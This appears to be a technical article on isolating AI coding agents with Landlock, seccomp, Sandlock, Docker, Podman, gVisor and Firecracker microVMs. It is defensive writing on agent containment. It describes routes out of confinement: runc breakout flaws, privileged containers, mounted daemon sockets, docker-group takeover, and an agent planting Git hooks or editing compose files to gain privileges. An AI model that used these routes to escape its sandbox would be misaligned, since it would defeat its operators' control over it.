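|---|---|
| 1 | Reading, writing, executing, creating and removing files |
| 2 | Control over moving and linking files between directories |
| 3 | Cutting files short |
| 4 | TCP ports |
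| 5 | Control commands to devices |
| 6 | Signals, and Unix sockets that have a name but no file |
| 7 | Options for logging refusals |
| 8 | Enforcement on all threads of a process at once |
| 9 | Unix sockets that appear as files |
| 10 | UDP ports |

Salaün's documentation for Linux 7.2, dated June 2026, covers all ten, but many machines run older kernels. The Linux kernel documentation's *landlock.rst* for Linux 6.19 covers TCP ports, signals and abstract Unix sockets (those without a file), but not UDP ports or Unix sockets that appear as files.

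Version 9 matters for agents because it removes the socket filter's all-or-nothing choice. Noack, who wrote the change, put the check in the kernel's lookup of the socket's path, and rules can allow particular paths. An operator could let an agent reach the program that signs Git commits but not Docker's socket.

Landlock's network rules are much less precise than its filesystem rules. They cover ports but not addresses, so a rule that allows TCP port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, allows connections to that port at any address. An operator who wants to limit the agent to certain sites still needs a proxy or a supervisor.

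Several details can catch out someone who writes a Landlock policy:

- As with Bubblewrap, files that were already open remain usable.
- Before version 8, enforcement covered only the calling thread and its later children. If an agent runtime with several threads confined itself, its other threads stayed free.
- A process under file restrictions cannot mount anything, so it cannot start Bubblewrap. An operator who wants both has to start Bubblewrap first and apply Landlock inside.
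- Rules for a directory also apply where a bind mount makes it appear elsewhere, but they don't carry over to an overlay built on top of it.

A program also has to handle kernels that lack some of these controls. Salaün recommends a best-effort approach, in which the program applies whatever the kernel supports, and the sample code continues without Landlock if the kernel lacks it. This makes sense for adding some protection against bugs in a trusted program, such as a document viewer. It is a poor default for running code that nobody has read, because the operator may think a limit is in force when the kernel doesn't support it.

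### Sandlock's division of labour

Wang and Zheng combine all these mechanisms in Sandlock, which they described in May 2026. Wang works for Multikernel Technologies, which makes Sandlock, so the evaluation is partly the company's account of its own product.

Sandlock's main rule is to enforce each limit at the earliest point where it can do so soundly. If a limit is known before a command starts, as with readable directories or permitted ports, Sandlock sets a fixed Landlock rule or seccomp filter in the kernel. If the limit depends on what the command does later, the seccomp filter sends that type of system call to a supervisor. If neither method can enforce the limit without a race condition, Sandlock blocks the operation. It also will not start on kernels older than Linux 6.12, which lack version 6 of Landlock, so that a policy never becomes weaker without warning.

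Sandlock starts a command by creating a child process, which applies Landlock to itself and then installs the seccomp filter. The child waits until the supervisor is listening before it loads the command, so none of the untrusted code runs unsupervised.

Suppose the policy allows connections to one package server. Sandlock looks up the server's address once, at the start, and keeps using it even if the name later points to a different address. When the command calls `connect`, the supervisor copies the destination and compares its copy with the permitted address. If they match, the supervisor duplicates the command's socket and connects the duplicate. The kernel never continues the original call. Because Sandlock needs a known address for every permitted name, the policy cannot include wildcards such as "any subdomain of example.com".

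If the policy restricts only TCP ports, Landlock enforces it without the supervisor. A local proxy enforces rules about particular web pages, but it can read encrypted requests only if the command trusts a certificate that Sandlock supplies.

Sandlock can pass the arguments of each `execve`, the system call that starts a program, to a function that the operator writes, and the function can tighten the policy for the rest of the run. For example, an operator could allow network access while `npm install` runs and withdraw it when the tests begin. Sandlock's supervisor can't make the call for the command, because `execve` replaces the program of whichever process makes it. It has to let the kernel continue the call, so it first freezes every thread and process that could change the arguments in memory. If it can't freeze them, it refuses the call.

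Wang and Zheng do not treat the program's name as a security boundary, because hostile code can rename a tool or include its own version. The function only signals when to change the limits, which the kernel rules and the supervisor's network checks enforce.

Sandlock can also redirect writes to a separate directory, so the operator can inspect the changes before keeping or discarding them. By default, the supervisor handles each file operation involved. An alternative avoids this extra step by using a special filesystem.

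The supervisor also counts processes and the memory they request. Wang and Zheng consider this good enough for buggy programs but say control groups are stronger against deliberate attempts to exhaust the kernel's memory.

Sandlock's filter refuses a list of dangerous system calls, sends some others to the supervisor and, against the manual's advice, allows the rest. This helps compatibility. Python, Node, `make` and pytest ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary directories. But sandboxed code could use a risky new system call until someone added it to the list.

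### How fast it is, and what the tests covered

Wang and Zheng measured Sandlock on a six-core AMD computer with 8 GB of memory. Running `/bin/echo`, a program that does almost nothing, took about 5 milliseconds longer in Sandlock than without it.

They then ran Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, with 50 clients and 100,000 requests. The table gives the medians of five runs.

| Measurement | No sandbox | Sandlock |
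|---|---|---|
| Writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 |
| Reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 |
| 99th-percentile response time | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms |

The differences in throughput are within the noise. Docker managed only about 76% of the unsandboxed rate.

Redis is a favourable test, though, because the supervisor has little to do once the server is listening. Wang and Zheng also tested an exchange of short messages in which the supervisor handled every send. The median round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds, while Docker added nothing measurable. They point out that an extra 35 microseconds hardly matters when a request to a language model takes at least a tenth of a second. That is fair for network traffic, but the delays could matter more for a test suite that opens thousands of files while the supervisor captures its changes, and they report no timing for that case.

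Sandlock's security tests are more limited. It enforced the policy correctly in ten checks, which included blocking a read outside the permitted directories and a connection to an unlisted host. These checks show that the basic rules work, but none of them tried to change a system call's argument after the supervisor had checked it and before the kernel used it. That is the hardest attack for the supervisor to prevent, and the claim that Sandlock prevents it rests on the design.

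Sakkinen's Landstrip also combines Landlock with seccomp notifications on Linux, and it accepts policies in the format of Anthropic's sandbox runtime. Sakkinen emphasizes keeping the agent and the sandbox in separate programs and processes so that they do not share an attack surface. Sandlock can run this way too, but it also lets an agent runtime apply the fixed Landlock rules to itself.

### What happens after the kernel allows a call

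Wang and Zheng's threat model excludes kernel flaws, and the threat model of any sandbox built only from these mechanisms would have to do the same, because once a call is allowed, the host's kernel runs its normal code for that call with full kernel privileges.

Practically every program needs the `openat` system call. Once the seccomp filter has allowed it, the kernel copies the file name from the process's memory, looks up each directory in the path, follows any symbolic links and runs the code for whichever filesystem holds the file. Landlock's check comes partway through this sequence, so some of the code has already run by the time it can refuse access. If the check succeeds, the rest runs as it would for any other process. A memory error anywhere in this code could let a program take control of the kernel, which enforces both the filter and the Landlock rules.

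Neither seccomp nor Landlock, for example, would keep a process from reaching the futex flaw that Whittaker described. So many programs need futexes that a seccomp filter has to allow them, and Landlock has no rule for futexes, which are neither files nor ports. Even a proof that the kernel executes every filter correctly would not help, because the filter would correctly allow the call.

Filters still shrink the attack surface, because most programs never use many of the system calls available to them and a filter can block those. Docker applies a default filter for this reason. Filters can also allow only some uses of a call that has many functions. For example, `ioctl` sends commands to devices and identifies each one by a plain number, which a filter can check. But the Linux kernel documentation states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox" and describes it as a way to expose less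 of the kernel.

How much seccomp can restrict a process depends on the work the process does. A program that only calculates can run with a handful of system calls, but a coding agent's commands need files, processes, threads, memory and often the network, which involve large and complicated parts of the kernel. Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM instead of their own tool when hostile users share a machine.

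## What do Docker and Podman add, and what do they still share with the host?

Docker and Podman build their sandboxes from the same kernel features as Bubblewrap. They add a way to package a program with the files it needs and a set of default restrictions that the user doesn't have to write. A container is a group of processes that run under these restrictions, with a file tree from a package called an image. The processes still send their system calls to the host's kernel.

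### From an image to a running process

Suppose ana has built an image called `project-tests`, which contains Python and pytest, and runs the tests in it:

```
docker run --rm -v /home/ana/project:/work -w /work project-tests pytest
```

The `docker` command sends the request through a Unix socket to Docker's daemon, a background service that manages images and containers. If the image isn't on the computer, the daemon downloads it. An image consists of layers, each holding the files that one build step added or changed. The daemon stacks these layers with an overlay and puts an empty, writable layer on top. If the tests change a file that came with the image, the change goes into the top layer and the image stays as it was. The top layer lasts only as long as the container, according to Docker's *Running containers*, and `--rm` removes the container when the tests finish.

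The `-v` option bind-mounts the project, which isn't in the image, at `/work`. The mount is writable by default, and the rest of ana's home directory isn't mounted.

An engine such as Docker manages images, storage and networks, but leaves a smaller program, the low-level runtime, to confine each container. Docker uses runc, which creates the namespaces, assembles the file tree, places the new process in a control group, drops Linux capabilities, applies AppArmor or SELinux rules, installs the seccomp filter and starts pytest. It then exits, and the kernel enforces these restrictions.

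Podman accepts nearly the same command. On hosts with version 2 of control groups, its default runtime is crun, according to Podman's manual.

### What the defaults restrict

Docker starts a container with these settings unless the image or the user changes them:

| Control | Docker's default |
|---|---|
| User | Root |
| User namespace | None, so root in the container has ID 0 on the host too |
| Linux capabilities | 14 of 41 |
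| System calls | A list of permitted calls that leaves out about 44 of more than 300 |
| AppArmor | A profile named `docker-default`, on hosts that use AppArmor |
| Network | Its own namespace, with outgoing connections allowed |
| Memory and processor time | No limit |

Root in a container has much less power than root on the host. It can change file owners, bypass file permissions and use low-numbered network ports, but it lacks the capabilities for mounting filesystems, loading kernel modules and setting the clock. Red Hat explains that a process cannot regain a dropped capability, even by running a setuid program. Test suites rarely need any of the 14 capabilities that remain, and Docker recommends removing every one that a process doesn't require.

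Some of the system calls that Docker's filter blocks involve things that namespaces don't separate, such as the calendar clock and the kernel's keyring, which stores keys and passwords for programs. Others, such as the io_uring calls, are blocked because flaws in the kernel code they reach have allowed container escapes. The filter also blocks sockets for the kernel's encryption interface, where a flaw (CVE-2026-31431) let programs gain privileges inside a container. Nearly every program needs the `socket` call, so Docker couldn't remove it from the list of permitted calls and blocked this one kind of socket instead. A list of permitted calls still needs changing when someone finds a flaw in the kernel code behind one of them.

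AppArmor and SELinux provide another check inside the kernel. SELinux, which Red Hat's distributions use, gives every process and file a label and compares the labels before it allows access. If a set-up mistake puts a host file into the container's file tree, SELinux may still block the container from opening it. Docker applies its AppArmor profile to containers but not to the daemon. It describes both this profile and its seccomp filter as "moderately protective"; both have to work with almost any program.

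These defaults do little against leaks and overload. Podman at least limits each container to 2,048 processes on hosts that support such a limit, according to Podman's manual. A stricter command for ana's tests would be:

```
docker run --rm \
    --network none \
    --read-only --tmpfs /tmp \
    --cap-drop ALL \
    --security-opt no-new-privileges \
    --user 1000:1000 \
    --memory 4g --pids-limit 512 \
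    -v /home/ana/project:/work -w /work \
    project-tests pytest
```

This makes the container similar to the Bubblewrap example, but adds resource limits and Docker's seccomp filter. The tests run under ana's user ID, assumed here to be 1000, and can write only to the project and temporary storage.

### A root daemon or an ordinary program

Docker's daemon normally runs as root. Anyone who can send it requests can start a container with the host's entire file tree mounted inside, and root in that container can change any file on the host. Docker therefore advises letting only trusted users control the daemon.

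Many developers add themselves to the `docker` group to use Docker without `sudo`. Docker warns that membership grants root-level privileges. If a developer runs an agent without a sandbox, membership removes one of the few remaining limits on the agent. If ana belongs to `docker`, test code that the agent runs inherits the membership and can take over the machine through the Docker daemon without exploiting a flaw.

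Podman has no daemon, so no root service has to wait for requests. `podman run` is an ordinary program that prepares the container itself and leaves behind a small monitor process called conmon. Podman can also run an optional service that provides a socket for programs that expect one.

The lack of a daemon doesn't by itself make a container safer. `sudo podman run` starts a container as root, just as Docker normally does. Docker can also run without root in *Rootless mode*, which puts the daemon and its containers inside a user namespace that an ordinary user creates. This reduces the damage a flaw in the daemon or runtime can do, but Rootless mode depends on unprivileged user namespaces, which some distributions restrict.

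### Who is root in a rootless container?

Images usually contain files that belong to several users, so a container needs more than one user ID. An ordinary user may map only their own, and the administrator therefore assigns each user a range of spare IDs in the file `/etc/subuid`. A line for ana might be:

```
ana:231072:65536
```

This gives ana 65,536 IDs, starting at 231072. Two small setuid programs, `newuidmap` and `newgidmap`, map the user and group IDs. They are the only setuid programs rootless Docker uses.

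According to Docker's *UID/GID mapping*, ID 0 in a rootless container becomes the host ID of the person running Docker. Any other ID *n* becomes 231072 + *n* − 1. Docker also has a mode called `userns-remap`, in which the daemon stays root and every container ID *n* becomes 231072 + *n*. For ana, whose own ID is 1000, this gives:

| ID in the container | Host ID, ordinary Docker | Host ID, rootless Docker | Host ID, `userns-remap` |
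|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (root) | 0 (root) | 1000 (ana) | 231072 |
| 1 | 1 | 231072 | 231073 |
| 1000 | 1000 (ana) | 232071 | 232072 |

Root in a rootless container is therefore ana on the host. If someone mounts the host's `/etc` in the container and the tests try to read `/etc/shadow`, which holds the host's password hashes, the kernel denies the request because the file belongs to root and the request comes from ana, user 1000. Inside the container, the file appears to belong to `nobody` because no container ID corresponds to the host's root. If someone mounted ana's `.ssh` directory instead, the tests could read the key.

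Red Hat considers it one of the main advantages of rootless containers that an attacker who escapes is still confined to an ordinary account. That is a strong limit on a server where the account only runs containers, but on a laptop the account also owns the source code, SSH keys and saved browser logins, which may be all the attacker wants.

`userns-remap` protects ana's files better after an escape, because root in the container maps to an ID that owns none of them. For the same reason, the tests cannot edit the project until ana changes its permissions. Docker points out that the daemon still runs as root, so a flaw in it could expose the whole machine.

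The mapping also changes what `--user 1000:1000` does in the stricter command above. Ordinary Docker runs the tests as ana, but rootless Docker runs them as host user 232071, who normally can't write to the project, so ana should leave the option out in rootless mode.

Resource limits may also not take effect. According to Docker's *Tips*, rootless mode ignores options such as `--memory` and `--pids-limit` unless the host uses systemd and version 2 of control groups. The container still starts, so the operator has to check the output of `docker info` to find out whether the limits apply.

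### Settings that undo the isolation

A single option can remove most of this protection, and people often add one to get a stubborn tool working.

`--privileged` is the broadest option. In Docker, it grants every Linux capability and access to all the host's devices, and it relaxes AppArmor or SELinux so that the container has nearly the same access to the host as a process outside it. According to Podman's manual, the option also disables the seccomp filter and read-only mounts, and such containers "can easily break out of confinement". In a rootless container, it cannot give a process more privileges than the user who started it, but ana's files are still exposed.

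Adding even one capability with `--cap-add` can weaken a container's isolation. Podman's manual lists `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, `CAP_SYS_PTRACE`, `CAP_MKNOD` and `CAP_SYS_MODULE` as particularly dangerous outside a user namespace. Docker's seccomp filter depends on the container's capabilities, so adding `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` also allows system calls that the filter would otherwise block.

Operators should never mount the engine's socket, `/var/run/docker.sock`, in an agent's container. The socket gives the agent the same control over the daemon as a member of the `docker` group has, including the ability to start containers on the host, outside the agent's restrictions. A rootless engine's socket gives access to the user's account instead of root's. Exposing the same interface on a network port is also risky, because containers may be able to reach it even when a firewall blocks other machines. Docker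 will not start with such a port unless the operator secures it with encryption.

A container that shares one of the host's namespaces loses the separation that its own namespace would provide. With `--pid=host`, the container can see the host's processes, and Podman's manual describes this setting as insecure. With `--network=host`, `localhost` inside the container refers to the host, so the container can reach any database or development server there that trusts local connections.

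Mounting all of `/home/ana` exposes the SSH keys to the agent. It also exposes the shell start-up files to changes, because the mount is writable by default. It is safer to mount only the project, with read-only access to any part the agent doesn't need to change.

Projects often record such options in a file like `compose.yaml`, which Docker uses to start a group of containers. If that file is in the directory the agent edits, the agent can add a mount or a privilege that takes effect the next time anyone starts the project. Operators should keep the settings for the agent's own container somewhere the agent can't write.

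### Three flaws in runc

Even a carefully configured container depends on its runtime to apply the settings. In *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, Sarai (2025) announced three high-severity flaws in the runc runtime on 5 November 2025. Some files under `/proc` control the whole kernel, and runc has to keep containers from writing to them. Each flaw could let a malicious container bypass that protection and take full control of the host.

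| Flaw | Affected versions of runc | What reduces the risk without an update |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-31133 | All known versions | A user namespace that excludes the host's root; a non-root user in the container; the default AppArmor profile |
| CVE-2025-52565 | 1.0.0-rc3 and later | A user namespace that excludes the host's root; a non-root user in the container; the default SELinux policy |
| CVE-2025-52881 | All known versions | Rootless containers |

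Versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 fix all three. AppArmor and SELinux protect less than the table suggests, because CVE-2025-52881 can also bypass their rules. An attacker could combine it with either of the other flaws to get past both.

The attacks require a container with a custom mount configuration, which can also come from a Dockerfile, the list of instructions for building an image. Sarai writes that people who run no untrusted images are not exposed, but an agent could be exposed during normal work if it clones a stranger's repository and builds its image.

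Choosing another runtime would not necessarily have helped. Sarai understood that crun (Podman's usual runtime) and youki, a third runtime, had similar flaws, and their developers were preparing fixes. The developers of LXC, an older container system, regard containers without user namespaces as fundamentally insecure, so they don't treat escapes from them as security flaws.

These mistakes were in runc, not in the kernel. runc finishes its set-up before the container's command starts, but in ordinary Docker it does this work as root, and the kernel then enforces the resulting configuration, including any mistakes. The trusted computing base therefore includes the runtime, the kernel and, in Docker's case, the daemon.

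Two of these flaws were in every known version of runc, despite its heavy use. This weakens Docker's argument that the kernel's namespace code is mature because production systems have exercised it since 2008. The fix for a flaw reported in 2019 did not prevent CVE-2025-52881. runc's developers had discussed such an attack at conferences and were still working on a broader defence when other researchers reported it. Afterwards they reviewed every place where runc writes to a file and found no more problems of this kind.

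### Agents that need containers of their own

Some projects use containers in their own tests. For example, ana's test suite might start a database in one. If ana asks the agent to repair a Dockerfile, the agent can check the repair only by building the image.

An ordinary container can't run a Docker daemon. The daemon has to create namespaces and mount file trees for the containers it starts, and Docker's default filter blocks the system calls for both. These calls reach some of the kernel code the filter is meant to protect.

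The common workarounds are the settings described above. `--privileged` lets the agent run its own daemon but removes most of the barriers between the agent and the host. If the agent is given the host's socket instead, its container stays restricted, but the agent controls a daemon that has no such restrictions. Running rootless Docker inside ordinary Docker is better because the inner daemon is not root, but the outer container still needs `--privileged` to turn off seccomp, AppArmor and the covers over sensitive files in `/proc`.

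An operator can sometimes avoid the problem. If the tests only need a database, a person or a fixed script can start it beforehand and connect it to the agent's container through a private network. A small service on the host could also start containers at the agent's request, choosing only from a short list. It would have to check every request, because one unchecked mount option could give the agent control of the host. Neither approach suits an agent that must build and run whatever a project contains.

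Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026) quotes the company's documentation as saying that containers "can't safely isolate something that needs its own Docker daemon". The article promotes Docker Sandboxes, which give each agent a Docker Engine inside a microVM, so Docker has a commercial reason to stress the problem. Still, its reference manuals support the claim, since even rootless Docker needs a privileged container when it runs inside one.

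The article still recommends hardened containers for agents when a developer reviews every step, but a developer who approves `docker build` or `pytest` has rarely read the code that the command will run.

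## What changes when an agent gets a kernel of its own?

An agent that builds container images needs a Docker daemon, and the daemon needs privileges that an ordinary container withholds. If the agent has its own kernel, it can have those privileges there and none on the host. Its commands still need memory, a disk and usually a network, so some code on the host has to provide them. gVisor and virtual machines differ in how much of that code a confined program can reach.

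### gVisor runs a kernel as an ordinary program

gVisor's main component is the Sentry, a Go program that provides most of the Linux system calls. It keeps its own tables of processes and open files and has its own network code. gVisor began at Google. Bradstock (2026), in *Open infrastructure for autonomous agents comes to CNCF*, announced its donation to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, the industry body behind the container manager Kubernetes. Docker users can install gVisor's runtime, `runsc`, alongside runc and select it with the option `--runtime=runsc`.

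Suppose ana's tests have opened `/work/app.py`. To read its first 4,096 bytes, they make the system call `read(5, buffer, 4096)`, where 5 is the number returned when they opened the file.

1. The call enters the host's kernel, where a seccomp filter returns the trap verdict. The kernel skips the call and sends the thread a signal.
2. A small piece of gVisor code in the same process catches the signal and passes the call's number and arguments to the Sentry through shared memory.
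3. The Sentry looks up file 5 in its own table. The host's kernel has no such entry for the tests. It has the real file open for the Sentry, under another number, say 23.
4. The Sentry checks that the tests opened the file for reading, then makes its own call to read from file 23.
5. The host's kernel runs the Sentry's own seccomp filter, which permits the call, and copies the data into memory that the Sentry shares with the tests.
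6. The Sentry returns the result, and the tests continue.

gVisor can replace a frequently used system call instruction with a jump to its own code, which avoids the cost of the signal.

Opening the file involves a helper process called the gofer, which starts with access to the container's directories. In older versions, the gofer opened every file for the Sentry. In newer versions, the gofer can give the Sentry a reference to each mounted directory at the start, and the Sentry then opens the files under that directory itself. This is faster, but the Sentry's filter has to permit more system calls.

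The host's kernel therefore handles only a short list of calls, with arguments that the Sentry has prepared. The futex flaw that Whittaker described would be harder to reach from inside gVisor, because the Sentry's own code handles the tests' futex calls. To escape through the Sentry, an attacker would have to take it over and then get past its filter and namespaces. Go's memory checks prevent many of the errors that let attackers take over C programs, but not logic errors.

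This slows down each system call a program makes. Calculations still run at full speed because the processor executes them directly, but compilers and test suites make many system calls to open and read thousands of small files. If each call took 2 microseconds longer, a build with 10 million calls would take 20 seconds longer.

The Sentry also has to imitate Linux closely enough for real programs to run. Wang and Zheng single out build tools that depend on fine details of system calls. Graphics processors (GPUs) are harder to support, because programs control them through `ioctl` commands that the manufacturer can change. In KubeFM's *GPU Containers as a Service* (2026), the engineer Landon Clipp explains that Google has to update gVisor for each new NVIDIA driver and supports only a handful of GPUs. Clipp therefore rejected gVisor for a GPU service.

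Neither drawback has kept gVisor from large deployments. Kim and Moritz (2026) report in *gVisor sandboxes for Ray clusters on GKE* that Google's cloud started 100,000 gVisor sandboxes in 17.3 seconds. The sandboxes were spread across thousands of machines, so each machine started at most about 50 on average, or three a second. The figure reflects Google's scheduling more than how fast one sandbox starts.

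### How the processor separates a guest from its host

gVisor intercepts system calls in software. A virtual machine relies on the processor, which has a host mode and a guest mode. Each mode has a privileged level for a kernel and an unprivileged level for programs. When pytest calls `openat` in a virtual machine, the processor switches to the guest's kernel and stays in guest mode. The host's kernel takes no part, so most system calls run at close to normal speed.

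The processor also separates memory. Programs use virtual addresses, which a kernel's page tables translate into physical ones. In a virtual machine there are two translations. Suppose pytest reads from address `0x7f3a10002000`:

| Translation | Who controls the tables | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guest virtual to guest physical | The guest's kernel | `0x1a4000` |
| Guest physical to host physical | The hypervisor | `0x84c1f000` |

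A hypervisor is software that uses this processor support to run several virtual machines on one computer and keep them apart. An attacker who controls a guest's kernel can write anything in the first set of tables, but the processor still translates the resulting addresses through the second set. The guest can't change that second set, and the hypervisor leaves other guests' memory out of it.

A full address lookup in a guest is slower than on an ordinary machine. With four levels of tables, an ordinary lookup takes four memory reads. In a guest, each of the four guest tables is at a guest physical address, so the processor needs four reads in the hypervisor's tables to find it and one more to read its entry. That makes 20 reads, and translating the final address adds four, for 24 in all. Processors keep recent translations in a cache, so programs rarely need all 24 reads.

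Some actions by the guest need the hypervisor, such as using a memory address that the hypervisor's tables don't cover. The processor then saves the guest's state and switches to host mode, which is called a VM exit. The hypervisor handles the cause and resumes the guest.

### The parts of Firecracker

On Linux, the hypervisor is KVM, which is part of the host's kernel. It controls the second set of page tables, receives the exits and emulates a few basic components, such as the interrupt controller. The virtual machine monitor, an ordinary process, emulates most other devices, supplies the guest's memory and calls KVM to run each virtual processor.

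Firecracker is such a monitor. The cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) wrote it in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors at compile time. AWS says it keeps Firecracker minimal: "If it's not clearly required for our mission, we won't build it." According to Browserbase's *What is Firecracker*, a microVM omits several parts of an ordinary virtual PC, including the BIOS (the start-up firmware) and the display adapter.

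Firecracker emulates five devices, according to the project's website: a disk, a network card, a socket for communication with the host, a serial console for text, and a keyboard controller that the guest uses only to shut down. Firecracker has since added optional devices, such as a source of random numbers, so the count depends on the configuration.

### Following a write to the guest's disk

Suppose ana's tests run in a Firecracker guest and save 4,096 bytes to a file.

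1. The tests call `write`. The guest's kernel copies the data into its own cache and the call returns. Nothing has left the guest.
2. Later, the guest's filesystem chooses a place on the virtual disk, say sector 81,920. The guest's disk driver puts a request in a queue in guest memory, with the sector number and the data's location and length.
3. The driver writes to an address that belongs to the virtual disk. No memory lies behind that address, so the processor exits to KVM.
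4. KVM matches the address to the disk, signals Firecracker and resumes the guest.
5. Firecracker copies the request from the queue and checks that the data lies within the guest's memory and the sectors within the disk. It then writes the data to a file on the host that serves as the disk. Sectors hold 512 bytes, so the write starts at byte 41,943,040.
6. The host's kernel carries out this write as it would for any other process.
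7. Firecracker records the result in guest memory, and KVM sends the guest an interrupt. The guest's driver marks the request as complete.

The guest can change a request in its memory while Firecracker is checking it, just as a program can change its arguments while a seccomp supervisor is checking them. Firecracker therefore has to copy the request once, then check and use that copy.

The host never receives the file's name. The guest's kernel looks up directories, follows symbolic links and checks permissions, and an attacker who exploits a flaw in that code gains control of the guest only. The tests can't make system calls to the host, but their actions still cause KVM to run and influence what Firecracker writes to the host's disk and network. Prasakis's claim that the host's kernel is "not reachable" from a microVM is therefore too strong. The guest has fewer ways to reach the host's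 kernel, and each accepts a much narrower range of requests.

Firecracker's virtual disks are also less convenient for a developer than a bind mount. Ana has to copy the project onto the virtual disk, or share it over a network, and then copy the agent's changes back. The extra step does let her inspect the changes before they reach the laptop.

### A sandbox for the monitor

Firecracker reads data that a hostile guest controls, so a flaw in it could let the guest take over the Firecracker process. A companion program, the jailer, limits what a compromised process can do. *Secure and fast microVMs for serverless computing*, a page about the project, calls the jailer "a second line of defense".

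The jailer starts with root privileges because it needs them to set up the restrictions. It places the process in control groups, which can limit its memory and processor time, and gives it a mount namespace whose root directory holds little more than the Firecracker program, the device files it needs and any disk images the operator adds. It can also put the process in separate PID and network namespaces. Finally, it switches to an unprivileged user and starts Firecracker, which installs its own seccomp filters, with a different list of permitted system calls for each type of thread.

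These are the same kernel features that Bubblewrap and Docker use, but the restrictions can be stricter here because Firecracker does one job and its developers can list the system calls it makes. The jailer can't contain an attack that exploits a flaw in KVM, because KVM is part of the host's kernel, which enforces the jailer's restrictions.

For a Firecracker guest to stay away from the host and from other guests, all of the following must work correctly:

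- the processor, including its microcode and virtualisation features;
- the firmware, which configures the hardware before the kernel starts and can keep running afterwards;
- KVM, along with the memory, storage and network code in the host's kernel that the guest's activity reaches;
- Firecracker, and the jailer's set-up;
- the operator's software that creates microVMs and assigns their disks and networks.

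The last item is easy to overlook, but if that software attaches one customer's disk to another customer's guest, Firecracker will serve the wrong data.

The guest's kernel is not on the list because the host has to stay safe even if an attacker controls that kernel. It still matters inside the guest, where it separates accounts. For example, ana's agent might keep a password under one account and run untrusted tests under another.

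Correct software doesn't rule out side channels, such as the timing of a shared cache. Many processors use simultaneous multithreading, in which one core runs two threads at once. According to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, AWS never lets two customers share a core this way, so their virtual machines don't use its private caches at the same time.

### QEMU, Kata Containers and the number of devices

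QEMU is a much more general monitor than Firecracker. It can emulate many kinds of whole computers, including their sound cards, display adapters and old disk controllers, and it contains well over a million lines of code, mostly in C. With KVM, it runs guests in the same processor mode and with the same two translations as Firecracker, so the main security difference between them is in the monitor.

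Every virtual device adds code that interprets input from the guest. The virtual disk parses queues, addresses and lengths, and one missing check could let a guest read or overwrite the monitor's memory. The code is exposed whenever the device is attached, even if the guest's normal software never uses the device. One of QEMU's best-known flaws was in its virtual floppy disk controller, which few guests needed.

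The number of devices is only a rough guide to risk, because a network card involves far more code than a keyboard controller that can only shut the machine down. An operator can also start QEMU with few devices, or confine it with namespaces and seccomp. Still, leaving a device out of the program altogether prevents anyone from attaching it by mistake and gives reviewers less code to read.

Kata Containers is a container runtime that starts a virtual machine for each container or group of containers, using a separate monitor such as QEMU or Firecracker. Each workload gets its own kernel, and developers keep their images and commands. Kata adds code on the host, which the operator has to trust, and a small program inside the guest that starts the containers.

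Operators may need the larger monitor for its hardware support. Clipp's GPU service uses Kata with QEMU, which can give a guest direct control of a physical device (passthrough). According to KubeFM, virtual machines with eight GPUs at first took more than 30 minutes to boot, and changes to the kernel and to how the devices were attached cut this to minutes. Firecracker's fast boot is irrelevant at those speeds. An agent that trains models needs the GPU, so its operator has to accept QEMU's extra code.

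### A microVM on a developer's laptop

Docker wrote its own virtual machine monitor for Docker Sandboxes, the microVMs it offers for coding agents, so Firecracker's published speeds don't apply to them. According to Docker, the monitor uses KVM on Linux and the built-in hypervisor on macOS and Windows.

Inside the microVM, the agent has root and can use `sudo`, install packages and run `docker build`. The sandbox's own Docker daemon has privileges only over the guest's kernel, and the agent can't see or control the host's containers. Each sandbox keeps its own copy of every image, which uses more disk space, and deleting the sandbox deletes those copies.

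Docker's proxy runs on the host, where it filters web traffic and keeps credentials out of the sandbox. Anthropic's proxy can do the same, but Docker's decrypts requests by default. Other TCP connections, such as SSH, need a rule for the address and port, and Docker blocks all UDP traffic. The strictest of its three standard policies allows only the sites the operator lists. Docker warns that the proxy may still let through a request that names an allowed site but reaches a different one through the same content delivery network.

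The larger gap is the project directory, which the host and guest share at the same path. A second kernel doesn't stop the agent from planting a Git hook or build script there for the developer's tools to run on the host. Docker advises reviewing such files after each session. The `--branch` option keeps the agent's work on a separate Git branch until someone merges it.

One user, writing for Docker, timed a full image build of a blog with thousands of images. It took 1 minute 45 seconds on the host and 1 minute 29 seconds in the sandbox. A virtual machine should not make a build faster, and the writer attributes the difference to normal variation. The comparison suggests that virtualisation adds little time to a long build, but this was one run of one project on one computer. The same user lost half an hour to a problem with a library built for 4 KB memory pages, because the sandbox, on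 an Apple laptop, used 16 KB pages.

Docker also runs these sandboxes on its own servers. The hosted version uses the same commands as the local one, so a developer can move work from a laptop to the cloud, according to InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026).

### Virtual machines inside virtual machines

A server rented from a cloud provider is usually a virtual machine already, so starting a microVM inside it requires nested virtualisation. An exit from the inner guest goes first to the provider's hypervisor, which has to pass it to the customer's hypervisor, so one exit can turn into several. Memory addresses now need three translations, but the processor supports only two, so the provider's hypervisor has to combine two sets of tables into one.

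Renting a whole physical machine avoids nested virtualization. AWS's *Enhancing Kubernetes workload isolation and security using Kata Containers* takes this approach. To save money, Browser Use, a company that rents browsers to agents, instead runs each browser in a Firecracker microVM on ordinary AWS servers, as Mato (2026) describes in *How We Made Cloud Browsers 3x Cheaper and Faster*. Mato concedes that this "should be slow", but reports that after much tuning a session starts in under a second, and the price has dropped from 6 cents to 2 cents an hour. Part of the saving may come from other changes, since the company replaced its whole earlier system at the same time.

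AWS also sells microVMs as a service called Lambda MicroVMs, which its *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control* describes as running code from users or AI models in Firecracker. InfoQ's *AWS Launches Lambda MicroVMs for Isolated Agent and User Code Execution* (2026) lists maximums of 16 virtual processors, 32 GB of memory and 32 GB of disk for each microVM, with state kept for up to eight hours. A quick launch depends on snapshots, which are saved copies of a guest's memory and devices that let a new microVM resume from a prepared state without booting. Snapshots need care because every microVM resumed from the same one starts with the same memory, including any passwords in it. These microVMs also share the state of a random-number generator unless the software refreshes it.

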